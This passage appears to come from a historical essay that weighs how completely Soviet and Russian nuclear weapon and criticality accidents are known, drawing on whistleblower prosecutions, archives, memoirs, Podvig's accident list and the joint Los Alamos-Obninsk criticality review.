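Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine officer who had inspected nuclear safety for the defense ministry, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write *The Russian Northern Fleet* in the mid-1990s. The report covered radioactive hazards from the fleet's submarines, spent fuel and waste. In October 1995 the Federal Security Service (FSB), the KGB's main successor inside Russia, searched Bellona's Murmansk office and seized a draft. The FSB objected particularly to the material on submarine accidents, which it said was secret. Nikitin and Bellona said the information came from open sources.

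The FSB arrested Nikitin on February 6, 1996, on a charge of treason through espionage, and held him for ten months. Bellona published the report that August anyway. In October 1998 the St. Petersburg City Court sent the case back for more investigation. On December 29, 1999, it acquitted him of all charges because they rested on secret, retroactive decrees. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2000, and that September its presidium rejected a last attempt by prosecutors to reopen the case. The European Court of Human Rights sets out this history in *Nikitin v. Russia* (2004).

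The material at issue was mostly about fires, sinkings and reactor failures on nuclear-powered submarines, so outsiders learned a lot from the report about the Russian navy's reactors but little about its warheads.

Grigory Pasko was a serving naval officer who wrote for the Pacific Fleet's newspaper. In 1993 he filmed a navy tanker dumping radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan, and Japanese television showed the footage. The FSB arrested him in Vladivostok on November 20, 1997, as he returned from Japan. In July 1999 the fleet's military court rejected the treason charge, convicted him of abusing his position, and freed him under an amnesty. Both sides appealed, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. On December 25, 2001, the military court convicted him of treason through espionage and sentenced him to four years. He left prison on parole in January 2003.

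Pasko's supporters saw the case as revenge for his reporting on nuclear waste, but he was convicted only over notes he had taken at a meeting of the fleet's commanders, which the court said he meant to give to a Japanese journalist. In *Pasko v. Russia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his rights and treated him as an officer who had collected military secrets, not as a journalist punished for an article. Both views could be right, since prosecutors can pick a strong charge against someone they want to punish for another reason. Either way, Russian officers who were considering speaking about the fleet's accidents would have noticed that he went to prison.

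### Officers who spoke after 1991

Russian insiders had spoken fairly freely in the years before these cases. In 1993 a government commission under the biologist Alexei Yablokov published figures on the navy's dumping of radioactive waste. Retired officers began to publish memoirs, some of which describe accidents. A retired general revealed the 1983 false alarm in the Soviet early-warning system.

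Valery Yarynich is probably the best-known case in the West. He was a colonel who had spent his career on the communications links of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. In the early 1990s he began discussing Soviet launch control with American specialists, and in February 1994 he explained some of it in the *New York Times*. The Center for Defense Information in Washington, which had also reprinted the American accident list, published his book *C3* in 2003. The book explains how launch orders would have reached the missiles, including through Perimeter, a backup system meant to work even if an attack had killed the leadership. Yarynich thought openness about such systems would make both countries safer. He does not appear to have been prosecuted.

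Yarynich could discuss structure and procedure, but not codes or the technical details of systems still in service, which remained state secrets. His knowledge was also limited. He knew about signals and would not normally have heard about an accident at one of the 12th Main Directorate's depots, so his silence about such accidents is no evidence of how many there were.

By then, Russia had partly replaced Soviet law with the 1993 law on state secrets, which forbids officials to classify information about the state of the environment or about accidents that endanger the public. On paper, this protects a Russian who reports a radiation accident better than some American rules would. But the law also lets the state classify information about nuclear weapons and military operations, so a witness to a weapon accident could not be sure which provision applied until a court decided.

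### How different were the risks?

Insiders in the United States also took risks when they disclosed information. The Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act both allow prison sentences for revealing nuclear or defense secrets. In 1985 a court convicted Samuel Morison, a US Navy intelligence analyst, for giving a magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard. In 2014 Los Alamos dismissed James Doyle, a political scientist, after officials decided that an article he had already published in favor of nuclear disarmament contained secrets. The laboratory said his dismissal was part of layoffs.

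Stevens and Nikitin make a useful comparison because officials changed the secrecy rules after the fact in both cases. The Energy Department raised the classification of Stevens's history after he had written it, which limited his readership for about twenty years. Prosecutors used a secret decree against Nikitin that the defense ministry had issued six months after his arrest. He spent ten months in detention and three more years as a defendant.

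These few cases were chosen because they became famous. No American appears to have gone to prison for revealing a nuclear weapon accident, but none in this group helped a foreign organization publish a catalogue, as Nikitin did. Russian courts also acquitted Nikitin, so for a while they were willing to rule against the FSB. Conditions later got worse. In 2004 a Moscow court sentenced Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher who said he had used only open sources, to fifteen years for treason. In 2023 Russian prosecutors declared Bellona an "undesirable" organization, which makes it a crime for Russians to take part in its work.

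The chance that a Soviet accident would be disclosed has therefore changed over time. Before the late 1980s, a witness who wanted to speak usually had to leave the country first, as the biologist Zhores Medvedev did. The chance of disclosure rose sharply around 1991 and has probably fallen since the mid-1990s, while many of the people who remembered the early Cold War were dying.

I would put more weight on the difference in what happened after insiders spoke. Peurifoy's warning reached a senator, then a newspaper, then a hearing where three laboratory directors answered questions. Schlosser could check the airmen's memories against released reports. Outsiders usually have nothing to check a Russian officer's recollection against, so they can't be sure of it even when it is honest and accurate.

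### What testimony cannot show

Even a careful witness's memory can be unreliable. Stevens wrote his account about a decade after the events, with files at hand, and warned that he might not have the whole story. He says the *Post* broke the SRAM-A story several days after the laboratory directors testified. A *Los Angeles Times* report from that week dates the first *Post* story to the morning of the Senate hearing. Stevens may have been thinking of another hearing or a later article. The order matters for judging whether the leak prompted the testimony.

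Less careful witnesses can make much larger errors. Readers have posted recollections under the Encyclopedia of Arkansas article on Damascus. One, who signs only with initials, says he helped recover the warhead, that it had broken open and leaked, and that its yield was 50 megatons, though the accepted figure is 9. He also says the Air Force discharged him on September 18, 1980, the day before the explosion threw the warhead out of the silo. Another veteran remembers searchers finding the silo door almost four miles away, while the article puts it about 600 feet away. Devlin posted there too, and his account of breaking into the complex matches the article. Readers can check these accounts only because other evidence about Damascus exists, which is rarely true of Soviet accidents.

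Testimony is also more likely to cover dramatic accidents, partly because more people see them. Suppose that each witness to an accident has a 1 percent chance of ever telling the public, independently of the others. An accident with five witnesses then has about a 5 percent chance of becoming known, and one with 200 witnesses has about an 87 percent chance. If threats cut each witness's chance of speaking to 0.1 percent, those figures fall to about 0.5 percent and 18 percent. These numbers are invented, and real witnesses influence each other. In this example, threats keep most accidents of both sizes secret, but most of the small ones would have stayed secret anyway. People also retell the big stories, so five accounts of the Damascus accident can look like more evidence than they are.

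If 200 people could have spoken safely about an accident and none did, their silence would be some reason to doubt that it happened, but if each of them risked prison, or if there were only five potential witnesses, silence would be expected either way. Such silence still occurs in the United States. In May 2014 an accident damaged a nuclear-armed missile in its silo while Pentagon-appointed experts were reviewing the missile force, and the Air Force did not tell them. The Southeast Missourian's *Air Force withheld nuclear mishap from Pentagon review team* reports that the Air Force also refused a 2015 FOIA request for the investigation report.

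## Soviet and Russian archives, memoirs and official histories

A historian who wanted to check a Russian officer's memory of an accident would look for the report that his unit sent up the chain of command. Such reports probably existed for most serious Soviet accidents, because party leaders expected to be told when one happened. The reports may not have survived, and few outsiders have been allowed into the archives that would hold them.

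### What opened after 1991

On August 24, 1991, days after a hard-line coup failed in Moscow, Russian president Boris Yeltsin ordered the Communist Party and the KGB to hand their archives to the Russian archive service. The service received the party's files, and historians were soon reading Central Committee papers, but the KGB's successors kept nearly all of the KGB's files. In 1992 officials declassified thousands more pages for a court case over Yeltsin's ban on the party, and foreign libraries could buy them on microfilm.

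Under two laws of July 1993, secret documents generally open after thirty years, unless a government commission extends the term. Access had already begun to shrink. Earlier that year a visiting researcher had found a Russian text about American prisoners in Vietnam, which caused a diplomatic row. The archive's director lost his job, and the staff restricted recent files.

The military archives never opened in the same way. The Defense Ministry keeps its central archive at Podolsk, near Moscow, and the navy and the nuclear industry hold their own records. Outsiders can see little of the material from after 1945. On a strict thirty-year count, reports on the two missile explosions of 1967 should have come up for release in 1997. Podvig, who has worked on Soviet nuclear history since the 1990s, cites no such report in his 2025 paper.

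The government did publish one large set of nuclear documents. Editors at the atomic ministry began issuing the series, *The USSR Atomic Project*, in 1998 under a presidential decree of February 1995. It is a rich source on how Soviet scientists built the first bombs, but it stops in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had armed missiles in silos or nuclear-armed submarines on patrol.

At least one high-level document about a weapon accident is public. The National Security Archive (2016) published the transcript of the Politburo session on the submarine K-219, which sank north of Bermuda after leaking fuel caused an explosion in a missile tube on October 3, 1986. The Soviet government had at first denied the Chernobyl disaster five months earlier, but this time it told the Americans and issued a public statement. The transcript records a discussion among political leaders and cannot replace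 the navy's technical investigation. The number of weapons lost is also unsettled. The National Security Archive puts about 30 warheads on K-219 alone, while Podvig counts 25 weapons on all three of the lost Soviet submarines that carried nuclear weapons. Some of K-219's missiles may have had more than one warhead, in which case the two sources are counting different things.

### Papers in private collections

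Some Soviet documents left the country with the people who had kept copies. Vitaly Kataev, a missile designer, joined the Central Committee's defense industry department in 1974 and worked on arms control there for years. He kept notebooks and documents, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. Podvig used them in a 2008 article on the Soviet missile buildup, and the journalist David Hoffman used them in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the arms race.

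The Kataev papers are good on plans and numbers. Podvig cites one document for the military's estimate that only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet officials would hardly have considered that estimate less sensitive than a depot fire. But Kataev collected the documents that reached him in a department that dealt with weapons programs and treaties, and Podvig doesn't cite the collection for any of the weapon accidents he describes.

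Dmitri Volkogonov, a general and historian who advised Yeltsin, had unusual access to closed archives and copied a great deal from them. His papers went to the Library of Congress after his death in 1995. They include one accident report to the Central Committee, *Report from M.V. Yegorov, Minister of Shipbuilding Industry of Union of SSR* (Yegorov, 1978), which states that a barge carrying radioactive waste had sunk. No weapon was involved, but if ministers normally reported such losses to the party leadership, someone presumably reported damaged warheads too.

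### Ukraine opens its files and Russia closes more

The KGB also had offices in the other Soviet republics, and some of their files stayed behind when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine's security service began to publish KGB documents on the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the early 2000s. In April 2015 the Ukrainian parliament passed a law that opened Soviet security files generally. In April 2021, for the thirty-fifth anniversary of the disaster, the security service published documents about earlier trouble at the plant, including a radiation release in 1982 that officials had covered up and emergencies at two reactors in 1984.

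Chernobyl was by then one of the most closely studied industrial sites in the world, yet most people had never heard of some of its accidents. That is a reason for caution about any Soviet facility whose files remain closed. Historians can infer less from it about weapons, because Chernobyl was a civil plant and the KGB officers who watched the armed forces reported to Moscow through a separate chain.

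Russia, by contrast, has tightened control over archives and military information since 2014. In March 2014 the commission on state secrets extended the secrecy of Soviet security-service files for another thirty years. In April 2016 Vladimir Putin put the federal archive agency directly under the president. When 14 sailors died in a fire on a nuclear-powered deep-sea vessel in July 2019, his spokesman said the full details were a state secret. In September 2021 the FSB published a list of unclassified military subjects, and anyone who collects information on them for foreigners risks being labeled a "foreign agent".

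### Official histories and memoirs

With so few documents, historians rely on what retired officers have published and on their former services' own histories. The history of the 12th Main Directorate is *Рожденные атомной эрой* ("Born of the Atomic Era"), whose first volume came out in 2007 and is free to read online. Podvig calls it semi-official and relies on it for how the directorate took over the weapons. He also reports that it mentions no accidents with non-strategic weapons, the shorter-range weapons that the directorate stored and moved in large numbers.

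The book's silence deserves little weight, because Verkhovtsev, who denies that any warhead ever had an accident, headed the directorate when it appeared. Even if he means only the warhead and not the missile under it, his denial is hard to reconcile with a case in which an explosion threw a warhead into a bay. His 2011 article also lists the founding rules for handling the weapons, including strict secrecy and giving each person access to only part of the work. Under such rules, few people would have seen any given mishap in a depot, and fewer would have understood it.

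The missile forces have been a little more open about their disasters. In 2012, a Russian newspaper for rocket forces veterans published an article marking fifty years of the office that maintained the missiles. The article covers the explosion of an R-16 missile on the pad at Baikonur on October 24, 1960, which killed 92 people, including the commander of the rocket forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin. Soviet newspapers reported at the time that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and they did not describe the explosion until 1989. The article's paragraph on 1967 describes how the UR-100, the most numerous Soviet intercontinental missile, entered service that year, but omits the two that blew up in their silos.

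Memoirs filled some of the gaps, mostly within about twenty years. Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile and space defenses, published his recollections in a military history journal in 1993. They are one of the main sources for the 1983 false alarm, which outsiders still know about mostly from the people involved. Yarynich's book and two histories of the warning system followed in 2003, and several articles on missile accidents in 2008. In 2002, Podvig also interviewed Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet strategic weapons program. Khromov told him that designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, a detail that rests on Khromov's memory alone.

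### Podvig's list of weapon accidents

Podvig's working paper, dated February 27, 2025 and posted online a year later, is the fullest attempt so far at a Soviet counterpart to the American record. It covers weapon accidents in about two pages. The main published sources for the Cold War cases he describes in any detail are two articles from July 2008. Vitaly Linnik's "Safety Is Guaranteed" appeared in a Russian defense weekly, and V. V. Korotkikh's "On the Brink of Catastrophe" appeared in the periodical *Moi gorod* ("My City").

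| Event | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aborted bomb test, November 1955 | A Tu-16 bomber landed with a live hydrogen bomb aboard because of bad weather | None given in the paper |
| Two UR-100 explosions, 1967 | Armed missiles exploded in their silos | Linnik's article, which Podvig treats as an official account |
| R-29 missile fire at Vilyuchinsk, Kamchatka, 1977 | A loading error damaged the fuel tanks of an armed missile, which burned and exploded | Korotkikh's article |
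| Fire on the submarine *Yekaterinburg*, December 2011 | A ballistic missile submarine burned in dry dock, possibly with 64 warheads aboard | Russian press reports, partly from unnamed naval officers |

The paper also covers the three lost submarines and the fires in port, though Podvig often can't tell whether the boats that burned had nuclear weapons aboard.

Linnik mentioned the silo explosions while explaining why the rocket forces had set up a system to monitor deployed missiles, and he gave few details. Podvig first inferred that the missiles were UR-100s because the forces were deploying so many of them at the time. It is now known that one of the explosions happened on August 5, 1967, in a division near Krasnoyarsk, when a missile's engines ignited in the silo. It killed 13 people. The regiment had been on duty for only nine months. The public account of the other explosion, in a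 division near Perm, is only about a sentence long.

In the aborted test, clouds over the test site kept the crew from dropping the RDS-37, the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb. Nothing broke, so it is not really an accident. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the bomb, describes the episode in his memoirs, so the case has support despite the missing footnote. Podvig thinks this may be the only time a Soviet or Russian aircraft landed with a live nuclear weapon.

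At Vilyuchinsk, a missile exploded and threw its nuclear warhead into the water, where a recovery team found it undamaged. Podvig's paper dates the accident to September 1977, but elsewhere he has given September 1976. The later year is more likely because the entry *K-477 Submarine* in the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects records an R-29 event in September 1977 on a submarine of the right class. The entry doesn't describe an accident, though, so it could refer to an ordinary launch. English-language accident lists also include a similar case, in which the submarine K-171 lost a warhead near Kamchatka on September 8, 1977. If this case and the catalog entry both refer to the Vilyuchinsk accident, at least one names the wrong submarine.

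Podvig left out two other stories he had heard because he could find no documented account of either. In one, sailors at a Northern Fleet base were loading a torpedo or a cruise missile onto a surface ship when the weapon launched by accident and came down on the far side of the bay. In the other, apparently in the 1990s, a missile caught fire while it hung from a crane during unloading. Leaving them out was sound, since neither story has a firm date and it isn't clear that either weapon was nuclear. But an American researcher who heard such a story could file a FOIA request about it, while Podvig had nowhere to send a similar request.

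### The *Yekaterinburg* fire

The December 29, 2011 fire is the best-documented case on the list, but its central fact is still disputed. According to Bellona's *Russian official’s offhand remark about nuclear submarine fire ignites fresh speculation* (2018), a welder's spark at a yard near Murmansk apparently started a smoldering fire under the submarine's rubber coating. Nineteen people were injured, and emergency crews had to submerge the boat repeatedly to put the fire out.

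The Defense Ministry announced at the time that all weapons had been unloaded before the submarine went into dock. About five weeks later, at the start of February 2012, Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister for the arms industry, admitted that there had been armaments aboard but didn't say which. He called this a "rude violation" of the repair rules, according to TASS's *Rogozin admits weapons were onboard nuclear sub during fire*. The magazine *Kommersant Vlast* then reported that the armaments included nuclear-tipped missiles and that an explosion could have scattered radioactive material, according to AP's *Russian Sub Had Nukes During December Fire* (2012). Later that month the deputy commander of the Northern Fleet, Vice Admiral Aleksander Vitko, said he knew "for sure" that the boat had been armed. The Barents Observer's *Northern Fleet* quotes him adding that he didn't know the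 command's current policy and would say no more.

In February 2018 Rogozin went further, telling a newspaper that the submarine had docked with torpedoes and its regular ballistic missiles, according to Popular Mechanics. Podvig posted at the time that Rogozin had confirmed nuclear warheads, though Rogozin had confirmed missiles, not warheads. The Northern Fleet told Bellona the next day that the missiles had no warheads on them. Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer whom the FSB had once prosecuted, was inclined to believe the fleet because repairing a submarine with warheads aboard would be a major breach of the rules, but he said he wasn't sure. Podvig's paper is more careful than his post, saying only that the submarine may have had 16 missiles and 64 warheads aboard and that nobody has officially confirmed it.

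The circumstantial evidence that warheads were aboard is fairly strong. Unloading the missiles would have taken time, and people would have noticed. Nikitin's argument from the rules is also much weaker once officials admit that the missiles stayed aboard in breach of them. However, *Vlast*'s report that the boat was about to go on patrol is uncertain, and people who studied photographs of the hull disagreed about it.

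Nobody could have hidden the fire, because local residents saw it from several kilometers away, television news covered it, and someone posted many photographs on a military forum. Arms Control Wonk's *On That Burning Russian SSBN* (2012) expresses amazement at how much open sources revealed about accidents in Russia's strategic forces. These sources established that there was a fire and, after some weeks, that weapons were present, but not whether 64 nuclear warheads, more than twice as many weapons as the Soviet Union lost on its three submarines, had nearly burned at a Russian shipyard.

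### Are the most serious accidents known?

Podvig writes that documents on Soviet accidents are "virtually nonexistent", yet he has fairly high confidence that the most serious incidents are known. Both can be true, because serious accidents leave witnesses even when there are no documents. When an explosion kills 13 men in a missile division, their families, the garrison and the replacement crew all know that something happened.

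His sources also come from different parts of the system. An air defense general described the false alarm, a writer on the rocket forces described the silo explosions, and an article about the Pacific submarine fleet described the Vilyuchinsk fire. No single office could have suppressed all three accounts. The official account of the silo explosions is somewhat more credible than Verkhovtsev's denial because it admits to deaths and embarrassment. It also states that these two were the only explosions of their kind, whereas a service that wanted to hide them altogether could have said nothing.

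The lack of new cases also supports his view. Every published source that Podvig cites for a Cold War weapon accident is from 2010 or earlier. If many serious accidents had remained hidden in the 2000s, one might expect a few to have surfaced since. But the tighter restrictions in Russia and the deaths of elderly witnesses would also keep new cases from surfacing, which weakens this evidence.

The number of sources per accident is less reassuring. Podvig can draw on many memoirs, but for the Vilyuchinsk fire he cites only one article, by Korotkikh. He may have chosen the best of several accounts, but without that article the fire might be missing from his list. When independent writers keep naming the same accidents, few are likely to be missing, but Podvig's footnotes show little of this overlap.

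Thinly documented accidents are also easy to forget. In a column on Schlosser's book, Podvig (2014) wrote that Moscow had had no serious accidents with deployed land-based missiles, apart from a few mobile launchers that rolled over. Yet he had written about the 1967 explosions six years earlier, and he included them again in his 2025 paper. The omission was probably a slip, but it is hard to imagine an American specialist forgetting the Damascus accident.

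A more substantial problem is the submarine K-429, which Podvig's paper doesn't name. It returned to its Pacific base in 1983 needing major repairs, and its crew went on leave, but according to Tereshkin (2000) its nuclear weapons stayed aboard. In late June the navy sent it back to sea under a captain who had not expected the assignment. It sank off Kamchatka, and 16 people died. Mikhailov, in *Soviet nuclear submarine disasters were exposed only under Gorbachev*, writes that the sinking became public only in the mid-1990s. His is a popular article, so the date is approximate. The navy later raised the submarine, which may be why it isn't among the three losses in Podvig's paper.

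Podvig's list is incomplete even for sinkings, since it omits K-429. That sinking is known, so it does not refute the claim that the serious cases are known, but it does conflict with his statement that there are no known accidents with non-strategic weapons. K-429 was an attack submarine armed with cruise missiles and torpedoes, and nuclear versions of those are non-strategic weapons by the usual definition. Podvig presumably had in mind the bombs, shells and short-range missiles that the 12th Main Directorate kept ashore.

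The public record shows no incidents involving those weapons, although the directorate moved very large numbers of them between depots for decades, mostly by rail. Podvig suggests that this is largely because the weapons were kept strictly separate from the regular forces and handled by a branch of the military that put safety first, but he allows that some incidents may have gone unreported. The American circular of 1967 has about a thousand entries from less than ten years, many of them mishaps in loading and transport. If Soviet crews had reported only one incident for every hundred American entries, there would still be about ten reports from a decade, and outsiders know of none. Secrecy is almost certainly why no minor incidents are publicly known, although it is possible that no train ever had a serious accident.

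How far this weakens Podvig's claim depends on what "serious" means. If it means an explosion, a sinking or many deaths, he is probably close to right, because many people see such events. Goldsboro was serious for a different reason, which only a few engineers understood at the time. If a warhead in a Soviet depot had accidentally become armed and a technician had made it safe, there might not even have been a crash to notice. The only people who knew could have been a three-man team sworn to secrecy, and their report would be in an archive that Podvig cannot enter.

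## The joint American-Russian list of criticality accidents

Russian specialists did open their records on one kind of nuclear accident, the *criticality accident*. This is an unintended chain reaction in uranium or plutonium, which can give nearby workers a lethal dose of radiation. In the 1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory, compiled a common list of these accidents with colleagues from Obninsk, near Moscow. American specialists had already published two editions without Russian help. Comparing those with the joint edition is the clearest available test of reporting bias, because the joint edition covers many of the same years with far more Soviet disclosure.

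### How it happens in a processing plant

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small amount of material, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. The reaction sustains itself, or "goes critical", once each split leads on average to one more. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split nuclei much more easily, so less than a kilogram of plutonium can go critical if it is dissolved. Shape also matters, since a thin pipe lets more neutrons escape than a squat tank holding the same liquid.

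Plants dissolve uranium and plutonium in acid to purify them, then move the liquid from tank to tank. If too much collects in the wrong tank, a nuclear chain reaction can multiply in a fraction of a second. Heat and gas bubbles then spread the liquid out, which usually stops the reaction without a bomb-like explosion.

The earliest plant accident on the joint list happened at Mayak on March 15, 1953. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes a storage area with 15 identical steel tanks of about 40 liters each. The rules allowed 500 grams of plutonium per tank and required some tanks, including 2 and 4, to stay empty. Workers had filled both anyway, and tank 4 held 566 grams. To make room for a delivery, two operators decided to move the contents of both into tank 18, which the log showed as empty. They expected a total of 26 liters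 containing 624 grams.

But somebody had already put 5 liters containing 224 grams into tank 18 without writing it down. The transfer brought the total to 31 liters and about 848 grams. Investigators later estimated that a chain reaction in that tank needed 30 liters and 825 grams.

The operator beside tank 18 disconnected the hose, saw the liquid foaming and felt that the tank was hot. He reconnected the hose, and the two men sucked the liquid back into tank 4, cooled it with water and acid, and split it between two other tanks. The building had no alarm, and neither man had any training in criticality. They did not realize what had happened and decided not to report it, then went on to receive the delivery.

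Two days later, the man who had stood beside the tank fell ill. He had received about 1,000 rad, roughly twice the dose that kills half of untreated people. He lost both legs but lived another 35 years. The investigation began after he asked for medical help, and it never established who had moved the 5 liters. The other operator received about 100 rad. If both men had been standing where the second operator was, the accident might never have been recorded, even in a secret file.

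### Before and after Russian cooperation

The first edition of the list was Stratton's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (1967). The 1989 revision, by Stratton and Smith, has the same title and describes 41 accidents. Of these, 33 happened with experiments and reactors, where people approach or start a chain reaction on purpose, and eight happened in processing plants, where nobody intends to start one. Seven of the plant accidents were American and one was British. Smith took much of his text from the 1967 edition, so that edition presumably had no Soviet plant accidents either.

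The 1989 edition has one Soviet entry, listed among the experiments and dated "1953 or 1954". It is based on a paper about two patients with radiation sickness, which two Soviet doctors presented at a 1955 conference in Geneva. The patients had been close to a "reactor", but the doctors gave no place, date or cause. The American compilers guessed that a small experimental assembly had gone critical. They were willing to cover Soviet accidents when they had information, as their appendix on Chernobyl shows.

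| Accidents listed | 1989 edition | 2000 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Processing plants, Soviet or Russian | 0 | 13 |
| Processing plants, American | 7 | 7 |
| Processing plants, other countries | 1 | 2 |
| Experiments and reactors, Soviet or Russian | 1 | 6 |
| Experiments and reactors, American | 26 | 26 |
| Experiments and reactors, other countries | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 60 |

A fair comparison has to leave out the 1997 Russian plant accident at Novosibirsk, because it happened after the 1989 edition appeared. The other 12 Russian accidents took place between 1953 and 1978. The 1989 edition listed 7 American plant accidents and no Soviet ones. With Russian records included, the count is 12 Soviet accidents and still 7 American ones, so the apparent American excess was due entirely to reporting bias.

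Most of the disclosure had come by September 1995, when the Obninsk specialists Frolov, Ryazanov and Sviridov presented the 12 Soviet accidents at a conference in Albuquerque. Schlesser (1997), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, the manual for a Los Alamos training course, reprints their paper and totals the casualties. The Soviet accidents killed five people, blinded one and led to amputations for two, while the seven American accidents killed two. None of the five Soviet deaths appears in the 1989 edition, so anyone who assumed then that fatal accidents would have become public was wrong. Podvig has better grounds for his similar confidence about serious weapon accidents, because he could draw on decades of post-Soviet memoirs.

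The missing accidents also distorted the lessons specialists drew. Stratton and Smith observed that every plant accident had involved a solution, and suggested that safety work might well concentrate on solutions. By then, a Soviet plant had already had an accident with solid metal, in December 1978, when two operators at the Siberian Chemical Combine near Tomsk moved ingots in and out of a glovebox in the wrong order.

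The reversed ranking is weak evidence that Soviet plants were more dangerous for the amount of work they did. If the risks had been equal, chance alone would have given the Soviet Union 12 or more of the 19 accidents about 18 percent of the time. American government reactors made roughly 100 metric tons of plutonium, while outside estimates put Soviet and Russian production at around 145, so the accident rates per ton are fairly close. This is a crude measure, though, because several of the accidents involved uranium.

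### Why the laboratory numbers still favor the Soviet Union

The joint list has 26 American accidents involving experiments and reactors, and only 6 Russian ones. Soviet laboratories may have done fewer experiments, or the Russian part of the list may still be incomplete.

Schlesser's manual gives a rough accident rate for the world outside Russia of 0.6 per thousand experiments, based on about 30 accidents in about 50,000 experiments. At that rate, six accidents would correspond to 10,000 experiments. That number is believable, because the Obninsk specialists write that their own laboratory did "thousands", and three other Russian institutes did more. If the true number was 20,000, one would expect 12 accidents, and the chance of six or fewer would be about 5 percent. No total seems to have been published.

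Sixteen of the 26 American accidents happened before 1958, compared with one Soviet accident. From 1958 on, the list has 10 American accidents and five Soviet ones. Most of the gap therefore comes from the early years of the two programs, when Americans were still learning how to do these experiments safely. In 1946, for example, a Los Alamos scientist was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

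The Soviet program may have had few such accidents because it did few such experiments. Frolov and his colleagues write that the program had almost no experimental data on criticality in its early years, and that Obninsk's specialized laboratory was not created until 1958. Mayak had to rely on calculations for its tanks until it set up its own experiments in late 1957. On this reading, the Americans had many of their early accidents in laboratories while learning what was dangerous, and the Soviets had more of theirs in plants because they lacked that knowledge. This explanation fits both halves of the list, though the weapons laboratory at Sarov was certainly experimenting with plutonium metal by 1953.

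The kinds of experiment also differed. A few of the American entries were deliberate tests that went further than planned. In 1954, experimenters in Idaho set off a power surge in a small reactor called BORAX. The surge released 135 megajoules instead of the expected 80, destroying the reactor but exposing nobody. A Soviet institute might not have filed a similar result as an accident.

Still, there are signs of omission. The 1989 edition's Soviet entry from "1953 or 1954" is missing from the 2000 edition, which adds 19 Russian accidents and one Japanese accident to the previous 41 but lists 60 instead of 61. The doses of the two patients in the missing entry, 300 and 450 roentgens, don't match the accident at Mayak in March 1953. The patients may have been hurt in the accident at Sarov that April, which the new list includes, or at a large reactor outside the list's scope. If neither is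 the case, the joint list omits an accident that Soviet doctors had made public in 1955.

According to its preface, the list includes "all of the Russian criticality accidents", but it has none from the Soviet navy. In August 1985 the reactor of the submarine K-431 went critical during refueling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, and the explosion killed ten men. Naval accidents may be missing because the list excludes large power reactors. Yet it includes SL-1, a small American reactor in Idaho that killed three men in 1961 when one of them apparently pulled out the central control rod by hand.

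The American half has at least one gap as well. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, a table covering Atomic Energy Commission sites, includes a minor accident at Los Alamos on May 18, 1967, that damaged nothing and is in neither the 1989 nor the 2000 edition. One missing case out of 27 would hardly affect the comparison, but it shows that even a laboratory's compilers can overlook an accident at their own site.

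### How the specialists compiled it

The work grew out of scientific exchanges after the Soviet Union broke up. By 1994 Los Alamos was in contact with four Russian institutes that dealt with criticality. The institute at Obninsk was the most useful for plant accidents, because its staff had regulatory responsibility for all four sites where such accidents had occurred: Mayak, the Siberian Chemical Combine, Electrostal and Novosibirsk. Three of its specialists became co-authors, and people at the plants and the weapons laboratories answered questions.

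The compilers used original Russian notes and talked to people who knew the accidents personally. They held many of these conversations by telephone, late at night in Russia so that it would be mid-morning for the Americans. When four scientists from the weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos, they answered questions for about three hours one evening at an American author's home in exchange for a meal. Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak did the same, then returned two evenings later for four more hours. The US Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded the project, which took nearly eight years.

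The extra years of questions seem to have changed at least one account. In April 1957 a chain reaction at Mayak killed an operator and made five others ill. (The waste tank explosion there five months later was a chemical accident.) In their 1995 paper, the Obninsk specialists said that staff had deviated from regulations and had not cleaned the equipment regularly. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the operator followed the available procedures. Two months earlier, the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning of the vessels with a simple acid rinse, and a crust of uranium then built up where it was hard to see. Both accounts have the same Russian authors, so they evidently accepted the correction.

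Several motives probably helped. Criticality specialists already studied each other's accidents. Hugh Paxton, a veteran of the Los Alamos experiments, explains in the foreword that the laboratory circulated accounts of its early accidents to discourage repetition. Frolov and his colleagues call the study of past accidents an important part of preventing new ones. According to the acknowledgments, Starodubtsev wanted an accurate and complete account of the seven accidents at Mayak.

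It must also have helped that disclosure carried little risk by then. The most recent Soviet accident was from 1978, and the size of a tank or the concentration of a solution reveals little about how to design a warhead. The engineers who talked had their institutes' approval, whereas Nikitin had helped a foreign environmental group and went to jail while this project was under way.

### What the joint list can still miss

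The Russian half of the list comes from Russian institutions, and outsiders can't search the files behind it. McLaughlin and colleagues say their descriptions are effectively all that is available on the Russian accidents. The Obninsk staff regulated the plants but also worked for the atomic ministry that owned them. An accident that a plant hid from its regulator would also be missing from the list.

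*Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999), a conference paper with a Los Alamos co-author, compares the reported conditions of 21 plant accidents with the known requirements for a chain reaction. The reports lacked enough information for detailed computer models, but hand calculations supported them. It is therefore unlikely that anyone invented an accident or badly garbled its description, though this method can't reveal accidents that nobody reported.

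Some chain reactions probably went unnoticed. The three earliest Soviet plant accidents happened without criticality alarms, and each killed or seriously injured someone. By December 1960 the affected area at Mayak had an alarm system, and the list starts to include accidents that did little harm, such as one that month in which nobody received more than about 5 rad. Any similar accidents in the 1950s may have gone undetected. The same may be true of the American plants, whose first listed accident was in June 1958, more than a decade after they began work.

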